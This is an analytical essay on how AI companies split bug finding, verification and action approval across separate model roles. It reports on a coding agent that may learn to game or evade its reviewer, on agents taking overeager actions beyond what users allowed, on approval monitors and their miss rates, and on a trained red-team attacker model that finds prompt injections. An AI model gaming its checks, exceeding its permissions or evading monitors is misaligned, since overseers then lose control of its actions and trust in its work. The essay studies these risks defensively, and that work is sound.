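| Anthropic's Code Review | Finding bugs, verifying them | Claude models and the customer's instructions | The runs and their tasks |
| Anthropic's bug search with Mythos Preview | Finding flaws, confirming them | The model | The session and the prompt |
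| Cloudflare's vulnerability search | Finding flaws, judging them | The code and the written finding | The prompt and, at a later stage, the model |
| Anthropic's auto mode | Acting, approving actions | The user's messages and the record of actions | The model call and its instructions |
| OpenAI's Auto-review | Acting, approving actions | The user's request | The agent and its task |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red | Attacking, defending | A family of starting models | The weights, and who may use them |

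### One model that writes and reviews code

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shares its underlying model with the reviewer that checks its work. Trębacz and colleagues taught the model to review code as a separate task during Codex training. Users can instruct the reviewer to shift its balance between recall and precision, but OpenAI favors precision because people bypass a reviewer that is slow or noisy.

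GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms when it was given only the changed lines. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had access to the whole codebase and could run code. Training it specifically for review helped further.

By October 2025 the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside OpenAI. Within the company, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. That percentage only roughly measures precision, because an author may ignore a correct comment about a trivial problem or follow a mistaken one to get the change approved.

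### Why OpenAI wants a different checker in training

Trębacz and colleagues don't want one verifier to serve both training and human-facing review, partly because only training can tolerate many false alarms. The checks that score Codex's practice answers can also use information that a reviewer of real code lacks. Suppose a practice task requires a list sorted by date. A check with this information can reject every unsorted list, while a reviewer that sees only the finished code has to guess whether the order matters. If the reviewer flags every unsorted list, it will annoy developers whose lists don't need sorting, but if the training check never flags them, Codex can leave lists unsorted without losing reward.

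Neither difference requires separate weights, since one model could in principle do both jobs with different instructions and information. A stronger reason for separation is that Codex trains against the checks and may learn to exploit their mistakes. If the same checker then reviewed Codex's finished code, it would miss the flaws that Codex had learned to get past it. A different reviewer offers some protection, though less if it shares Codex's weights.

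### Watching for a coder that evades its reviewer

Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to game or avoid its own checks. They say there is no clean way to measure this, so they compare how the reviewer does on code written by Codex and code written by people. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex wrote entirely by itself in the cloud. Authors act on 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both.

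These percentages cover only the comments the reviewer makes, so they could stay the same even if more flaws evaded it. Suppose Codex's changes contain 100 flaws, and the reviewer reports 60 of them along with 60 false alarms. If authors fix only the real flaws, they act on half of the comments. If the reviewer later reports only 30 of 100 flaws, along with 30 false alarms, authors still act on half. The number of comments has fallen, but that would also happen if Codex had started writing better code.

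Another test comes closer to measuring recall. Trębacz and colleagues took problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had verified, then measured how many the current reviewer found with different amounts of computation. Even with a small fraction of the tokens spent on writing the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. But it consistently found more of the known problems in human code than in model-written code, and its results on model-written code fell faster as the budget shrank. Blind spots shared by the reviewer and the model that wrote the code could explain this, or the model's bugs could be subtler. The test leaves out any flaw that the earlier reviewer missed, so it cannot reveal a blind spot common to both reviewers.

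OpenAI has also seen fewer merged changes that later need bug fixes. This is useful evidence because these bugs can include ones that every reviewer missed, but better code from Codex would produce the same trend.

### Separate runs of one model

Anthropic's Code Review divides the search for problems among several Claude agents that work in parallel. According to the product's documentation, *Code Review*, each agent looks for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks the candidates against the code's behavior to remove false positives. The system merges duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments, but leaves approval to a person.

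Anthropic designed the product for depth over speed. A review takes about 20 minutes and generally costs $15 to $25. The share of code changes at Anthropic that receive substantive review comments has risen from 16% before the company adopted it to 54% now. Engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect.

Anthropic's 1% and OpenAI's 52.7% could describe the same reviewer, because the first is the share of comments marked incorrect and the second is the share acted on. Suppose a reviewer makes 100 comments and 70 are right. Code authors fix 53 of those problems and leave the other 17 because they are minor. They mark one of the 30 wrong comments as incorrect and ignore the rest. The reviewer's precision is 70%, with 53% of its comments acted on and 1% marked incorrect. It is therefore hard to tell from Anthropic's figure how many false alarms remain after verification, or how many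 that step removed.

The roles in Code Review are also less separate than the division into agents suggests. Customers can write a file of review instructions, which the system gives to every agent. One of Anthropic's sample instructions requires claims about the code's behavior to cite a specific line. This makes sense for a confirmer, but a finder that receives the same instruction may drop a suspicion it can't yet support, which goes against Anthropic's advice on prompting finders.

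### A confirmer for importance as well as truth

Anthropic used a similar division to search for unknown security flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, a model initially offered only to selected organizations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model first rates each file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. Separate agents then take one file each so that they don't keep finding the same flaw, starting with the highest-rated files. Each agent reads the code, runs the program to check suspected bugs, and reports either no bug or a bug with a proof of concept.

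A final Mythos Preview agent receives the bug report and is prompted to judge whether it is "real and interesting". The finder has already done much of the work of confirming the bug, so the final agent mainly judges its importance. Carlini and colleagues use this agent to remove bugs that are technically valid but minor, such as those that affect one user in a million under obscure conditions.

This works partly because most of the flaws they describe are memory errors, which a standard testing tool can detect as a program runs. In an earlier project, Anthropic reported 112 Firefox bugs that Claude Opus 4.6 had found, and all of them were real. When a mechanical test is that reliable, a second model's opinion on whether a bug exists adds little. The case for a separate confirmer is stronger for flaws in a program's logic, which no such tool can confirm.

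### False alarms before filtering

Professional security contractors reviewed 198 of the Mythos Preview reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Bruce Schneier, a security writer, and David Lie found this incomplete because Anthropic had not published how often the model wrongly flagged code before filtering (*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier on Security). Without that rate, outsiders could not judge whether the published successes were typical or how much skilled human work the system still needed.

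The missing rate also affects how to divide the roles. A list of 198 good reports could come from 220 raw flags or from 20,000. With 220, most of the finder's flags were good, and a confirmer is almost unnecessary. With 20,000, the system depends on the confirmer, and even a small error rate among its rejections could lose many real flaws.

Anthropic has since published *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update on its program to secure important software. It reports that people assessed 1,752 findings the model had rated high or critical, and that 90.6% of them were real and 62.4% deserved a high or critical rating. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) still called the company's refusal to release details a big problem.

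By November 2, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before any triage. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those as real. Outsiders now have a count of the raw output, but they still lack its false-alarm rate, because Anthropic sends the most severe findings for review first and the reviewed ones are therefore not a random sample. If only half of the unreviewed candidates were real, about 57% of all 37,966 would be real.

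The confirmed findings also include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Counting these is reasonable when judging whether a model can recognize a flaw, but less so when judging how useful its reports are.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, questions the high confirmation rate. Garrity found 202 fixed findings, 245 withdrawn ones and two duplicates in an earlier version of Anthropic's public ledger. But a withdrawal does not always mean a false alarm, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when an edit to its details requires a new one. The results for curl, the file-transfer program, are clearer. Of the five reports its maintainer received, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability, though five reports are too few to estimate a general rate.

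Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers may have reasons to play down flaws in their own software, but the outside assessments in May also lowered many of Claude's ratings. Models may therefore be better at confirming that a flaw is real than at judging how severe it is. Using one step to confirm the flaw and another to confirm its severity would let a team check each judgment separately.

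### A different model as judge

Cloudflare gives the clearest argument for using different models. Its *Project Glasswing* (May 2026) describes adding an agent that tries to disprove each finding. This agent uses a different prompt and model from the finder, and it cannot report findings of its own. Cloudflare says that setting two agents against each other works far better than telling one agent to be careful, but gives no figures.

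The ban on new findings, like the bans that Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss, keeps the confirmer's job narrow. A reader can then judge its work by the findings it accepts and rejects.

A month later, Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026) describes a larger system with two parts, discovery and validation, that run on different models. In discovery, hunters search for flaws, ordinary code confirms that the files they cite exist, and an isolated agent then tries to disprove each finding. In validation, the second model removes duplicates and judges whether each flaw matters in Cloudflare's live systems.

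Cloudflare expects a model with different weights and training data to act as an unbiased third party. This is too optimistic, because the models' errors are correlated. Its other reason is that providers change or withdraw their models, and a system that can swap one for another keeps working when they do. That benefit does not depend on the second model being a better judge.

The company reports how many findings passed through each stage:

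| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Raw candidates from the discovery part | 20,799 |
| Candidates that survived its validation step | About 12,057 |
| Total after another search system added its findings | 13,841 |
| Duplicates removed | 5,442 |
| Findings set aside as low risk or as filed against the wrong code | 1,154 |
| Findings left for engineers | 7,245 |

The largest cut, about 8,740 candidates, came before the second model ran, so it can't be evidence for changing models. The cut also wasn't all false alarms, because it included duplicates, findings that someone had to reproduce by hand and findings that Cloudflare sent elsewhere. The validator's rejection rate had fallen from 40% to 11%. If 11% applies to all 20,799 candidates, the validator rejected only about 2,300.

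After removing duplicates, the second model's part of the system set aside 1,154 of the remaining 8,399 findings, or 14%. Many of these may have described real weaknesses that posed little risk in practice or belonged to another team. The judging agent could also search Cloudflare's internal documents, tickets and configuration, so a fresh session of the original model with the same access might have set aside many of the same findings.

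Cloudflare attributes the falling rejection rate to better background information for the hunters. A more lenient validator would also lower the rate, but the system guards against this by requiring a proof of concept for every confirmed finding. The proof must run as a test on the original code, so a hunter cannot edit the program to create the flaw it reports. If no proof works, Cloudflare treats the finding as false. This rule probably makes the results more trustworthy, whichever model judges them.

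The proof requirement may also discard real flaws that are hard to demonstrate. Cloudflare doesn't claim a false-negative rate, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. It does know that a single search misses bugs, because one run of its original, simpler tool found only about half of what several runs found together.

### Separate approval of an agent's actions

Some systems confirm actions instead of bug reports. When a coding agent tries to delete files or send data over the internet, someone has to decide whether to allow it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of the permission requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and that many stop paying close attention.

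In auto mode, a two-stage classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 decides whether to block an action. The first stage is told to block when in doubt and answers yes or no without reasoning. If it flags an action for blocking, the second stage examines the same material and is told to reason carefully. The two prompts differ only in their final instruction, so Anthropic's tests give an unusually direct measure of the effect of a confirming step.

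| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The harmless actions come from 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. The overeager actions are 52 real cases in which Claude went beyond what the user had allowed, and the leaks are 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

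The second stage kept about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the correct flags on overeager actions. The good confirmer in the invented example of 1,000 code changes performed almost identically. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the first stage alone would flag about nine of them along with 849 harmless actions, a precision of 1%. Adding the second stage would leave about eight dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, raising precision to 17%.

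The classifier misses a substantial share of overeager actions, but with only 52 cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

The same model ran both stages, so a confirmer can remove most false alarms without having different weights. The results don't show whether a different model would have kept more of the correct flags. They also don't separate the effect of the new instruction from the effect of reasoning, because the second stage changed both.

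Anthropic also tested what the approving classifier should see. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at catching overeager actions. When it saw only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest overeager ones, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested. This supports giving a confirmer the facts it needs to judge a case while withholding the other role's arguments.

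Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that the classifier blocks actions at a steady rate however long a session lasts. It also suggests that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions than manual approval, but that comparison comes from real use, and people who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

### An approver with no task to finish

OpenAI's equivalent is Auto-review, a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it can work without permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the roles are separated because training optimizes the main agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat the need for approval as another obstacle. The approving agent only has to decide whether an action should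 go ahead. OpenAI also finds a policy easier to test and improve when a model call is used only to apply that policy.

The case for a separate approver resembles Tirole's argument for giving a finance ministry control over a troubled project. A model can feel pressure to finish a task because of the current conversation or habits learned in training. Using a separate call for approval removes the conversation, but may not remove the habits if the approver's training also rewarded finished tasks. Even then, the approver's instructions don't contain an unfinished task.

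In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

On real requests that users had approved, Auto-review agreed 99.1% of the time. If every user had been right, its false-alarm rate would be 0.9%, but users sometimes approve commands they don't understand, so some of those denials may have been correct. An approver that allowed everything would score 100% on this test, which is why OpenAI also measured recall on dangerous cases:

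- **Overeager actions.** Auto-review denied 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, for example by weakening security or doing something irreversible.
- **Prompt injection.** This is text in a web page, file or other source that tries to redirect an agent. Auto-review denied 99.3% of artificial cases in the main categories. The figure drops to 90.2% when the test includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI considers many of those misses too minor to block.
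- **MonitoringBench.** On the hard version of this test, Auto-review rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the action sequences.

Artificial cases may be easier than real ones. Anthropic's two-stage classifier caught about 94% of the artificial data leaks but 83% of the real overeager actions, though the two sets also involved different kinds of danger. OpenAI's 90.3% therefore doesn't show that its approver is better than Anthropic's.

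Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. In their tests, it wrongly approved some commands, and they do not expect it to stop a model that strategically hides its intentions. The system ends a session after repeated denials, and OpenAI monitors for attempts to game the approver.

### An attacker that stays inside the company

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, separates the roles most completely. It is a model trained to find prompt injections and other failures in OpenAI's models before outsiders do. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) started with the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained the model against a group of defender models that were learning at the same time. Training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models, so a separate attacker of this kind is expensive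 to train.

The attacker earns a reward for a valid, successful attack, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task. A defender that refused every task would therefore gain little, which avoids the useless equilibrium that La Malfa and colleagues describe. The two rewards are usually not zero-sum, unlike those in Liu and colleagues' shared-weight self-play.

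In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow kind of attack. Training against many defenders, especially ones with different strengths, encouraged it to look for each one's particular weakness. In one test with nine fixed defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on others. A shared-weight system has only one live defender, the model itself, although its developer could add older models as opponents.

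Wallace and colleagues also ran smaller experiments to see whether the attacker needs to keep learning. They trained defenders against a fixed attacker, a fixed attacker that could test and revise its attacks, and an attacker trained through self-play. The defender that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust. This is clearer evidence for a learning attacker than the AdvGame results on HarmBench, where an attacker that never improved was almost as useful. But the attacker and defender had separate weights in all of these experiments, so they don't test whether the two roles should share weights.

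According to OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), the company keeps GPT-Red separate from its released models so that malicious actors can't use the attack skills trained into it. This reason for separation is unrelated to how well a model learns in either role. OpenAI uses only the attacks from GPT-Red in later models, as training examples.

The attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human attackers. Part of that advantage comes from testing attacks on the defender and revising them. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it couldn't do this, and considerably better when it could.

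OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, whose Sol version fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A model trained on one attacker's methods should do well against that attacker, so results on other attacks are more informative. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in the competition's human-written set, apart from one that the grader scored wrongly. But those attacks were not written for GPT-5.6, and people who could study the new model might find some that work.

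### The missing comparison

Almost none of these companies has published results for the same system with the roles combined. Anthropic's test of auto mode with and without its second stage comes closest, but the same model ran both stages. There is no figure for a reviewer with its own weights to compare with OpenAI's 52.7%.

The companies also changed several things at once. Cloudflare's later judge differs from its hunters in model, instructions and access to internal information, and any of these could explain its decisions. A company is more likely to describe an arrangement that worked than one it abandoned. Studies of firms have the same problem, but these companies could run the experiment themselves.

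Cloudflare, for example, could save a batch of raw candidates and have each one judged in the finder's own conversation, in a fresh session of the same model, and by a different model. Every judge would need the same tools, background information and computing budget. Security experts would then check a random sample of the findings that each judge accepted and rejected. The rejected findings matter most because companies rarely examine them. If 5% of the rejected findings were real, a sample of 200 would contain about ten real ones. Cloudflare spends almost all of its discovery budget on searching for candidates, so judging the same candidates three times should add relatively little computing, although the experts' time would be more expensive.
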